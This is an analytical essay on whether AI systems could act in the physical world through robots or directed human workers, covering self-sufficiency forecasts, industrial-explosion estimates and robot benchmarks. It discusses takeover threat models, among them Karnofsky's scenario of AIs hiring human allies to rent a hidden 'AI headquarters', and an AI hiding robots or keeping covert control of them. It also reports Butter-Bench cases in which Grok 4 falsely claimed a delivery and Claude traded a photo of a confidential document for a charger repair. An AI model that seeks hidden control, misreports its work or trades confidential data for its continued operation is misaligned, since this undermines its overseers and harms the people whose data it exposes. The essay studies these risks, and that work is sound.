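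A total ban would sacrifice the benefits they describe. Butler concedes that self-driving cars may appear safer than human drivers, but he would restrict them anyway. Even under his ban, an AI could still pay or persuade people to act for it. But robots can be useful without being safe, and their usefulness makes them harder to refuse later. Alt and colleagues compare the problem to cities that planners built around cars and now struggle to change. Once a hospital or port has been rebuilt around robots, removing them could do serious harm.

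A narrower treaty could keep AI out of weapons and robot factories while letting it drive cars and fold laundry. That would give up fewer of the benefits, but it would still require trust between rival states that are competing to build these machines.

### What changes when the body is a gift

A body that people provide for an AI normally has an owner who knows where it is, a contract that sets out its purpose, and someone with the authority to switch it off. An AI that obtained a robot by theft or deception would have reason to hide it, so people might not know there was a robot to switch off.

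An off switch is less reassuring for a large fleet of robots. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting them down could mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make this faster, but it would also give attackers a way in and raise privacy concerns. A robot able to alter its hardware might remove its safety mechanisms.

People also tend to trust what they have chosen to bring in. BCG's *how physical ai is reshaping robotics today* (2026) warns that a human-like body suggests general ability that the machine may not have. An owner might therefore let a robot carry hot soup near a child because it looks able to. People would not extend the same trust to a robot they knew was stolen.

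Being given robots also changes the reasoning of a system that wants physical means. It avoids the risk of being caught acquiring them, which weighed against doing so in the earlier toy choice. Its best plan may be to do good work and wait for more robots, which looks exactly like the behaviour of a harmless system. The owner can still take the robots back, so the risk moves from when the system acquires them to when someone tries to withdraw them.

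### Telling the two apart

Growth in the number of robots under AI control can't show whether AI systems sought them, because growth would be expected either way. Where and when the number grows is more informative. If people are the cause, robots should go where labour is expensive or customers are lonely, and orders should fall when the robots disappoint buyers. Continued growth without customers or budgets to explain it would suggest that an AI system had sought the robots.

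Whether people gave an AI system a body unasked will become harder to judge as companies ask AI systems what to buy. If a model slightly favoured robots in its advice, the resulting orders would look like ordinary demand. Researchers could test for this by asking a model to choose equipment for many imaginary businesses. Each choice would include two robots with the same price and performance, one controlled by the model and the other by unrelated software. A model choosing only for the business's benefit should pick each about equally often. If it consistently picked the robot it would control, that would be evidence that it was seeking a body.

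How a system responds when its owner takes a robot away is also evidence of whether it wanted a body. A system that was merely given one should let it go once the job no longer requires it, even if nobody is watching. A system that wanted the body might exaggerate how useful it is, delay handing it over or keep a hidden way of controlling it.

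## Whether an AI can rely on human labour or must first replace it

An AI whose owner can take back its robots depends on that owner, as well as on the people who generate its electricity and repair its servers. Some writers think this dependence would hardly restrain a capable AI, because it could get people to do whatever it needed. Others think the dependence is a strong check that will last for decades.

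Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, offers a milestone for assessing the dispute in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). A self-sufficient AI is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its own hardware and also grow. At first it might grow only by fitting more copies onto the same chips, but later it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new power stations.

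To meet the definition, an AI must have the necessary machines in place as well as the know-how. If people still run the power stations, an AI isn't self-sufficient, even if it could run them through robots. Cotra doubts that the gap between being able to do such work and actually doing it would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work.

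An AI could fall well short of this milestone and still be powerful. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for essential physical jobs. The ability to act through people is therefore separate from the ability to survive without them, and evidence about one can be poor evidence about the other.

### The case that directing people is enough

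*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, discusses how AIs could be dangerous without bodies. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, sets aside why AIs would turn against people and asks what would happen if they did. He also assumes that they are no cleverer than skilled humans, so his argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

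Karnofsky's argument depends on how many copies of an AI could run at once. Using figures from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts this at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, with every copy able to do what a person can do from a computer. These figures are guesses about a future system, but even if the number of copies is ten times too high, there would still be 30 million workers.

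Such a population could recruit human allies, control robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money from research and financial trading. Karnofsky compares it to a huge and growing number of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about them, even though they would have no physical presence on Earth.

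Karnofsky argues that AIs would try to keep people from switching off their servers by getting an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment safely. Human allies could rent it in their own names, so the authorities might see nothing odd about it. Renting computing time is even easier, since the customer doesn't normally have to appear in person.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. They also describe how hundreds of people turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because of text from a language model that had not been trying to gather a crowd. The parade shows that text from a program can move people around a city, but getting people to turn up for an evening's entertainment is much easier than getting them to maintain a power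 station for years.

The best argument that an AI could rely on human labour is that an ordinary economy already lets buyers use the labour of people they never meet. A company can order a thousand chips without knowing how to make one. It also doesn't have to persuade the miners, chemists and lorry drivers involved to support its aims, because they work for wages. An AI with money and a few human allies to sign contracts could buy things in the same way.

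Both comparisons, though, leave out that the AIs in Karnofsky's story would get their electricity from the society they were attacking. People on another planet would have their own air and food, and a crime boss gets his meals from the prison. Karnofsky expects the AIs' headquarters to build factories eventually, but an open conflict would put the AIs at risk until those factories could supply everything they needed.

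### The case that dependence is a lasting check

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI which killed everyone today would also doom itself. The electricity grid needs people to run power plants and replace broken parts. GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI models, last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, in which only a few companies can do each step and much of the knowledge is unwritten, learned by engineers on the job.

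AI Impacts argues that even if a very capable AI could work out how to do all this alone, it would have to practise first to be sure, and people are much more likely to notice an AI making semiconductors than one lying about its motives. The AI could also force or persuade the relevant workers to help, but there are a great many of them in many countries. If the AI does not care about dying, it probably has no long-term goals, which also weakens the usual reason for expecting it to seize control.

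A reader replied that the post doesn't cover the problem from the AI's side and so leaves out obvious partial remedies, such as stockpiling spare chips or running fewer copies of the AI. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

AI Impacts makes a good argument that an AI with long-term goals has reason not to kill the people who keep it running, at least until it can replace them. But that does not give it a reason to leave them in charge. A factory owner depends on the workers without taking orders from them. The workers have some power over the owner because they can stop work, but only if they know what they are working for and can agree to stop. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs would make sure that most people never found out what they were working for.

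### Repair, touch, know-how and distance

*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Lee thinks machines will take a long time to replace people.

Lee's favourite example is Starship's delivery robot, a small wheeled box that brings people lunch at four miles an hour. He saw it on a university campus six years earlier, when it seemed to work well, and wrote that such robots would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability problems, repairs, human maintenance work and thin profits.

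He expects humanoid robots to have the same trouble. A prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will find it worth using, however clever its software.

Lee also doubts that robots' hands are good enough, for reasons similar to Brooks's about touch. Cotra thinks that weak software is the bigger problem. Damon Binder (2026) offers evidence for her view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Human operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such crude equipment, a good enough program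 might too. This makes touch look like a smaller obstacle than Lee suggests, but it doesn't show that robots could be kept in repair without people, since people maintained those arms.

An AI may find workers' know-how harder to replace than their physical labour. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. They would have to relearn what thousands of people had known, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

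Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work will be profitable, and that more capable systems will learn faster from textbooks and their own mistakes. Lee isn't sure that companies will do this training. If the routine jobs in a chip factory are already automated, replacing the remaining staff saves their salaries but may not produce many more chips. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories, which need trained staff who are in short supply. That gives companies a strong motive to automate chipmaking, but a weaker one to automate the production of the thousands of less profitable products that chip factories depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of the work of making those products.

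Distance is another problem. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and deal with whatever goes wrong at a mine in Chile. Even if a robot does 99% of each job, a person has to be nearby for the other 1%, and one person can't cover sites that are far apart.

### Two very different forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

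Cotra has since set out three more precise milestones in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when machines could keep it going without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. Parity implies adequacy, because if the industry would stop without people, removing the AI could not slow it more.

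Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that Cotra's median date for parity in AI production, which includes chips, factories and power, is mid-2032. Its author's median for a similar milestone, which also covers winning wars, is late 2034. Cotra's date suggests she expects AI to become at least barely self-sufficient by 2032, well within her ten years. These are personal judgments by people who read each other's forecasts, so their rough agreement adds little evidence.

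Cotra and Lee extrapolate from different histories. Lee looks at delivery robots and Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, and Waymo still needs years to build up its fleet. Cotra looks at language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time because they trained on a very broad range of text. She expects physical skills to develop in a similar way.

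Self-sufficiency requires both software and machinery, so its timing depends on whichever takes longer to develop. This supports Lee's view. But engineers developed his examples, delivery robots and self-driving cars, mostly without help from advanced AI, and Cotra's forecast assumes a lot of such help. His examples may therefore make future progress look slower than it will be.

### People with cameras and earpieces

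Cotra and Lee come closer to agreeing on a weaker milestone. Cotra describes an AI population kept running by people without any special expertise, who wear cameras and earpieces while the AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doubts that anyone would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

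Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need. Cotra suggests thousands, working alongside millions of robots. Lee first says tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether it is millions or hundreds of millions, but that it is far more than thousands. He adds that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies wouldn't need people, because it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

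Even a small share of work left to humans could require many people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If the number is 50 million and machines took over 95% of the work, the rest would still occupy 2.5 million people. At 99%, it would occupy 500,000. To reduce the number to 5,000, machines would have to do 99.99%. The same step from 99% to 99.99% proved very hard to predict at Waymo. These figures exclude the extra people needed because the tasks are far apart.

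An AI population could also save labour by giving up much of what the present economy provides, such as fashion shops and tax advice. But its human workers would still need food, housing and medicine, which also take workers to provide. Lee seems to have the better case on how many human workers would be needed in the near future. Cotra's figure of thousands looks plausible only once automation is nearly complete, when full self-sufficiency might be close.

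The number of people an AI depends on matters a great deal for safety. While it depends on millions, it needs either a working economy or the obedience of a whole population. Cotra points out that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough.

### From directed workers to robot factories

An AI might rely on human labour at first and use the proceeds to replace it. Davidson and Hadshar describe such a sequence in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. An industrial explosion is a period in which machines make more machines at an accelerating rate. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. In the next, robots run factories that build more robots. The last stage uses very small machines.

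Workers directed by an AI would carry phones or other sensors so that it could watch and advise them as they worked. The AI could also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought expects all this to come first because it requires better software but not better robots.

Forethought estimates that output could rise about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good advice might double what a typical worker does. The best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm, so better management might triple output. Output would double again as office workers moved to manual jobs after AI had taken over their old ones. Multiplying 2 × 3 × 2 gives 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10.

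This estimate is probably too high. The best firms do well partly because they employ good workers and own good equipment, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same advantage twice. The last factor also assumes enough tools and machines for twice as many manual workers. With more cautious factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.5, the result would be 4.5. Even that would be a huge change and give whoever controlled the AI far more resources for building robots.

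For the robot stage, Forethought starts with a hypothetical humanoid that costs $100,000 and can do any manual job. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The robot produces three times as much as the worker because it works day and night, and Forethought assumes that good direction doubles its output again. Its work is therefore worth $240,000 a year, which repays its cost in about five months.

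It doesn't follow that the number of robots would double every five months, because the $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. Manufacturers spread that cost over many years of production. If they normally spread it over ten years but the number of robots has to double in one, each robot's share is ten times as large. Building quickly is also expensive. A new factory usually takes one or two years to build, and doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks.

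Forethought thinks these problems mostly go away if a doubling takes two years. The factory cost per robot would then be five times the usual amount. Forethought says each robot would earn six times as much as in five months, but 24 months is only 4.8 times as long. The error makes little difference, because the factory is only part of what a robot costs. If the factory accounted for half of a robot's usual $100,000 cost, the full cost would rise to $300,000, and the robot would earn $480,000 in two years.

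On this basis, Forethought first estimates one to two years. It then shortens this to about a year or less, assuming that human thinking makes up half the cost of a robot and that AI could do this thinking much more cheaply. The note's closing summary gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

These calculations leave out repairs, which are Lee's main concern. If the robot could work only eight hours a day because of charging and maintenance, it would earn $80,000 a year and take 15 months to repay its cost. It would also have to last that long, because the number of robots shrinks if they wear out before earning the cost of their replacements.

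### Checking the figures

Forethought also estimates the doubling time by comparing what factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. Citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, it reports that US manufacturing produced $2.6bn of value in 2022 using $5.4bn of physical capital. At that rate, manufacturing would need about two years to produce as much capital as it uses.

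The printed amounts are far too small. Manufacturing added $2.668 trillion of value in 2022 according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, which tabulates the bureau's data, and $2.6845 trillion according to an earlier revision in the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025). The capital figure must be wrong by a similar amount. CEIC's *Net Stock of Private Fixed Assets*, which republishes the bureau's data, lists $458 billion of capital for the construction industry alone. A figure of $5.4 trillion for manufacturing is believable, since it would be about 8% of the $66.4 trillion of all private fixed assets in CEIC's *Net Stock of Fixed Assets and Consumer Durable Goods*.

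Forethought evidently wrote billions instead of trillions in both figures, so the ratio is still about two years. A more serious weakness is that factories also make things that can't become part of another factory. Nondurable goods, such as food and fuel, accounted for 48% of manufacturing value added in 2022. Factories also rely on mines, power stations and railways, whose capital would have to grow too.

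Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested all of its output. He uses government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He finds that such an economy could double about once a year, or in well under two years when he allows for construction delays. If it reinvested only half of its output, a doubling would take 20 months. The tables are from 2017 and describe factories designed for human workers, so he thinks the true rate could be higher.

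The start would be slower because few suitable robots exist and the machines for making more are scarce. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

He also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is a good reply to the claim that a few tasks that are hard to automate would stop the economy growing, but not to Lee's argument. Such an economy could be 20 times larger than today's and still collapse if its people died or refused to work, so an AI could become rich long before it could do without them.

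*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, covers factories and parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that the number has been doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

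A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else used any. Denain and Rivière assume that demand soars at the end of 2027 because robots have become very useful. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They don't count any help robots might give in building more robots.

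Output would have to double between 12 and 13 times to go from 16,000 robots a year to 100 million. That would take a little over six years at the recent pace, almost 13 at one doubling a year, and about 25 at one every two years. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots, which fits yearly doubling fairly well. He and Cotra therefore seem to disagree more about when someone will build a robot worth mass-producing than about how fast factories can grow.

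### A route without large robots

Some of the disagreement is about machines that copy themselves rather than about factories. Cotra thinks AI systems much more intelligent than people might skip humanoid robots and develop very small machines of this kind, perhaps partly biological. The last stage Forethought describes is similar. Forethought notes that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests that physical things with brains can multiply much faster than factories do.

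But nobody knows how to make animals from scratch, and fruit flies can't make computer chips. Lee notes that engineers can build airplanes but are nowhere near building something that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, though it might take decades. Cotra doesn't think anyone can safely give this route a very low probability. There is little evidence either way, because the answer depends on how quickly a future AI could invent a technology that doesn't exist yet.

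### What would change their minds

Both will watch humanoid robots over the next two or three years. Lee wants to see how many robots companies make, what the robots can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would persuade him that he was wrong, even if the robots were not especially good. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do a great deal if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

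Cotra would like to see graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots factories produce. She also wants to know why robots lack good hands, and whether anyone could build an excellent one for $100 million. If nobody could, the obstacle would be a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of customers. She expects general-purpose robot models to improve noticeably, and would push back her forecast for the robot route if they didn't improve at all.

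She also wants someone to map all of AI production, from mines and power plants to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. The map would show which jobs people do, which machines do, and how many people could drop out without affecting the AI systems. If her forecast is right, that number should fall steadily.

Cotra and Lee might interpret the same result differently. Suppose that in three years specialised machines have taken over many more jobs in mines and chip factories, but companies have sold few humanoids. Cotra would count this as progress, because fewer people would be keeping the AI systems running. Lee would see it as evidence for his own view, because the machines would be bolted to the floor and people would still carry parts to them and fix them when they break.

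## How well AI models can control robots today

Cotra and Lee both plan to watch how robots develop, but they expect different parts to limit the robots. When a robot drops a cup, the cause may be its hand or any of several programs that turned an instruction into a movement.

### From a request to a movement

Large models respond too slowly to control a moving arm directly, so robot makers usually split the work into layers. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement that Figure and Google DeepMind use. A language model plans the task and interacts with people, and a vision-language-action model carries out each step. This second model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, such as joint angles and gripper positions. Motor controllers then turn those numbers into electric current.

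| Layer | What it does | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Supply pictures of the scene | About 30 a second |
| Planning language model | Chooses the next step | Several times a second for a small model, once every few seconds for a large one |
| Vision-language-action model | Puts out movements | About 50 to 200 a second |
| Motor controllers | Correct each motor's position and force | About 1,000 a second |

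Control rates vary between robots. Figure says that in its Helix system, the planning network runs 7 to 9 times a second and the network that moves the body runs 200 times a second. In logs published by Sharrock and colleagues, one large language model took six seconds to choose its next action after sending a message, and another took ten. A hand moving at half a metre a second travels one centimetre between commands if they arrive 50 times a second, but three metres if they arrive every six seconds.

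*From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on robot models, uses the example request "put the mug next to the plate". The planner first has to identify which mug the person means, and it may pick the wrong one if there are two. It then passes a short instruction, such as "pick up the blue mug", to the vision-language-action model, which steers the gripper towards the handle. Many of these models generate about a second of movement at a time, so if the mug slides, the gripper may close where the mug used to be. The gripper may also squeeze too lightly, which is hard to see on camera because the gripper hides the handle. Finally, the planner has to check in a new picture that the mug is standing beside the plate. If it skips this check, it may report success when the mug is on the floor.

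The planner in Figure's system has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), far fewer than the best language models. Sharrock and colleagues infer that tasks like unloading a dishwasher depend mainly on the layer that makes the movements, and that a smarter planner wouldn't yet help much. They expect planning to matter more as movement improves.

### Passing the butter

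Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, wanted to know how well the best language models of October 2025 could plan for a household robot, so they chose a robot simple enough to need no vision-language-action model. It was a small wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The language model picked actions such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on a map, taking a photograph or sending someone a message, and ordinary navigation software steered the robot.

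The job was to "pass the butter". Five tasks each covered one part of this: finding packages by the door, working out which one held the butter, noticing that the user had moved, waiting for the user to confirm taking the butter, and planning a long route in steps of at most four metres. The sixth was a full delivery, with a 15-minute time limit but no limit on step length. Every model tried each task five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the tasks or the building.

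| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Pick the bag with butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait for confirmation | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Full delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

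Three other models did worse, including Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained specially for reasoning about robots and which averaged 27%. Each model had only five attempts per task, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Claude, 12 successes to 11 in 30 attempts each, could be due to chance. The gap between the models and the people is far too large for chance to explain.

The models made several kinds of error, according to the logs. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and headed back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Claude turned too far one way and then too far the other while trying to get a better look at the right bag, and gave up with the words "I'm lost!" Models planning a long route often picked points in a straight line to the target, ignoring the walls. The researchers attributed Claude's 60% on that task to luck, because repeated failures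 made the robot drift around a corner until it was close enough to finish.

Some models also tried to take the robot down a flight of stairs. They avoided stairs once they were told that the robot had wheels, but one drove closer to photograph the stairs as a warning and went over the edge. In another test, the researchers led Claude to believe that its battery was low and its charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger if it sent a picture of a confidential document on someone's screen. Claude sent the picture. This looks like a trade for continued operation, the instrumental goal that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential.

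All of these models are now outdated, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 would achieve. The scores are better evidence of why these models failed. The robot's body can't be the reason, because the people used the same slow robot and saw the same pictures.

### Programming a robot dog

A language model can also control a robot by writing software for it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of four Anthropic staff were each given a four-legged robot and asked to make it fetch a beach ball. None of them had much experience with robots. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

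The teams first used the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to connect a laptop to the robot, read data from its camera and laser scanner, and write their own program for driving it. In the last phase, the robot was supposed to find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

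Claude helped most with connecting to the hardware. This robot can be connected to in several ways, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, abandoned the easiest method and still had no connection by lunchtime, so the organisers gave them a hint. The team with Claude told the robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot in time. The team's program detected the ball by its green colour, and failed at first when the ball lay on artificial grass.

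Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself, though the team with Claude came close. The experiment was small, with only two teams working for one day. All eight participants used Claude daily, so working without it may have slowed the other team more than it would slow most people.

Anthropic had also tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that experiment, could do the tasks alone, but it couldn't even connect to the robot. Ten months later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. Claude did the work three times, with a researcher only plugging in the laptop, typing the first prompt, and approving the model's commands and its move to each new task.

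Claude took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average on the four programming tasks that both human teams had finished. The team that Claude had helped the year before had taken 181 minutes, and the team without Claude had taken 361. Claude wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with 10,309 for the team it had helped. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had not set out to make its models better at robotics.

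The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage, because the people were learning as they went and had to coordinate with each other. Experienced roboticists would have been quicker. But the change from failing at the first step to finishing in minutes doesn't depend on how fast the people were. An agent that can connect to an unfamiliar machine without a specialist has overcome one of the practical obstacles to using machines.

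Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball to push it back, but pushed it off course. People with the handheld controller could do this after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball without a human driver, so the robot was capable of the task. Claude lacked fine moment-to-moment control. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do it with more time and better supporting software.

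### Robots in unfamiliar places

Neither robot had hands. The best results for robots with arms mostly come from companies that sell robot models. One is the American start-up Physical Intelligence, whose π0.5 model could work in unfamiliar homes. The company said at the time that π0.5 was not meant to learn new skills or show much dexterity, and that it didn't always succeed on the first attempt.

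Its successor, described in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), can reportedly follow instructions for tasks absent from its training data, including using kitchen appliances that were new to it. It also got one type of robot to fold laundry without any folding data from that type. The company calls these the first signs that a robot model can recombine skills to solve new problems. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that π0.7 combines a four-billion-parameter language model with a smaller network that produces the movements.

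Longer jobs are also becoming possible. These can require a robot to keep track of earlier steps, such as which cupboards it has already searched. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence gave its models a form of memory that lets them work on tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

Robots look less capable in tests with published scores. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded robot movements. The model succeeded 74.5% of the time in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and 57.4% of the time in a newer version, RoboCasa365. The second score beat the previous record by 10.8 percentage points, and the largest gains were on combinations of tasks that the model had not trained on. This suggests that the progress is not just better memory for familiar tasks. A robot that failed at about two kitchen tasks in five would still need someone nearby.

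Planning is a separate problem. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could plan long household jobs from instructions in ordinary language. Even the best models reached only 59% of the individual goals and completed 16% of the whole jobs. The second figure is lower because a job fails if any one of its goals is missed.

Real robots face difficulties that simulations leave out. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a cheap test rig, a small arm in a box with fixed lighting, that any laboratory can copy. Researchers ran seven models on it in more than 800 trials. ACT, an older method that learns by imitation and doesn't use a language model, succeeded in 18% of trials under conditions like those of its training and 8% when the researchers changed the conditions. It never stacked one block on another. These scores illustrate how far a robot's success rate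 can fall when its surroundings change slightly, though they don't indicate how well π0.7 would do.

Zhu and Cai conclude in their review that robotics has shown what is feasible within limits, but not yet that robots are reliable in open settings without human supervision. This fairly summarizes the results published up to August 2026. A company can truthfully report that its robot made an espresso on an unfamiliar machine without saying how many attempts it took.

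### Price, repairs and remote help

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, a small number compared with almost any other industrial product. Price is no longer the main obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree put its small R1 humanoid on sale at $5,900 in July 2025, and that October the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, at $20,000. Both prices are far below the $100,000 that Forethought assumed, but that was for a hypothetical robot that could do any manual job. 1X planned to have its staff operate NEO remotely for chores that it couldn't yet do.

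Lee's argument depends most on how long a robot works before it breaks, which sales and prices don't measure. Suppose a repair visit costs $200. If the robot needs one after every ten hours of work, repairs alone cost $20 an hour, roughly what an American manual worker earns. If it needs one every 500 hours, they cost 40 cents an hour. A robot can therefore be cheap to buy but too expensive to use, and makers who advertise a price without a repair record leave out the more important number.

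The same goes for teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. A video of a robot folding shirts looks the same whether a model or a hidden person moves the arms. One of the few published figures comes from a laundry where Physical Intelligence's model controlled a robot made by its partner, Weave Robotics. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the robot ran by itself 92% of the time. In a separate warehouse trial, the model packed 165 items an hour.

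A robot that works alone for 92% of an eight-hour shift needs help for about 38 minutes. If those minutes came in one block, one operator could look after up to 12 such robots in turn. But robots get stuck unpredictably, sometimes at the same time, so one operator could cover fewer. This would still take much less labour than having one person per robot. The robots still depend on people, though, because without help one tangled sheet could stop a robot for good. These figures come from the company and its partner, who also chose the job.

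People also use teleoperation to teach robots. In one common method, a person moves one robot arm while a second arm copies it. The person repeats a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, and a neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. The method has worked well for handling towels, which can bunch up in too many ways for anyone to write rules for each one.

### Hands or minds

Brooks bases his case that hands are the limit partly on the history of robot hands. The parallel gripper, which has two fingers that open and close like pliers, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong, sturdy and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. He expects it will be more than ten years before anyone profits from humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

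When robots are taught by teleoperation, the limits of their hands also limit what the software learns. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that the operator can't feel the forces on the robot's wrist or anything its fingers touch, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Holson puts the precision at one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a T-shirt but not to put a key in a lock. A network that learns only from such recordings has no examples of more precise movements.

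Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* goes further and argues that hands would hold robots back even with superintelligent software, because robot hands are often surprisingly weak and better software can't make their motors stronger. It accepts that such software could build perfect simulations and find the best way to learn from them.

Cotra thinks the software is more likely to be the problem, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, a good enough model could make existing humanoids useful almost immediately. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Physical Intelligence researchers Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg also say that a lack of intelligence has held robotics back more than hardware has. Their company sells that intelligence, and Sequoia is an investment firm, so their agreement is limited evidence for her view.

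A much better test is to have a person operate the same robot. If the person can do the job and the model can't, the body is good enough and the software is the problem. In both Butter-Bench and Project Fetch, people succeeded where the model failed. This clearly supports Cotra's view for those robots, but they only had to roll around or nudge a ball, so the results don't contradict Brooks's argument, which is about fingers.

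Holson's proposed "Robot Olympics" comes closer to testing finger dexterity. It has fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. For example, the robot has to hang up a man's shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and clean peanut butter off its own hand. In September 2025, Brooks cited these tasks as examples of what robot hands couldn't do. By December, Physical Intelligence had got robots to do most of them, using cameras and simple grippers with no human-like sense of touch.

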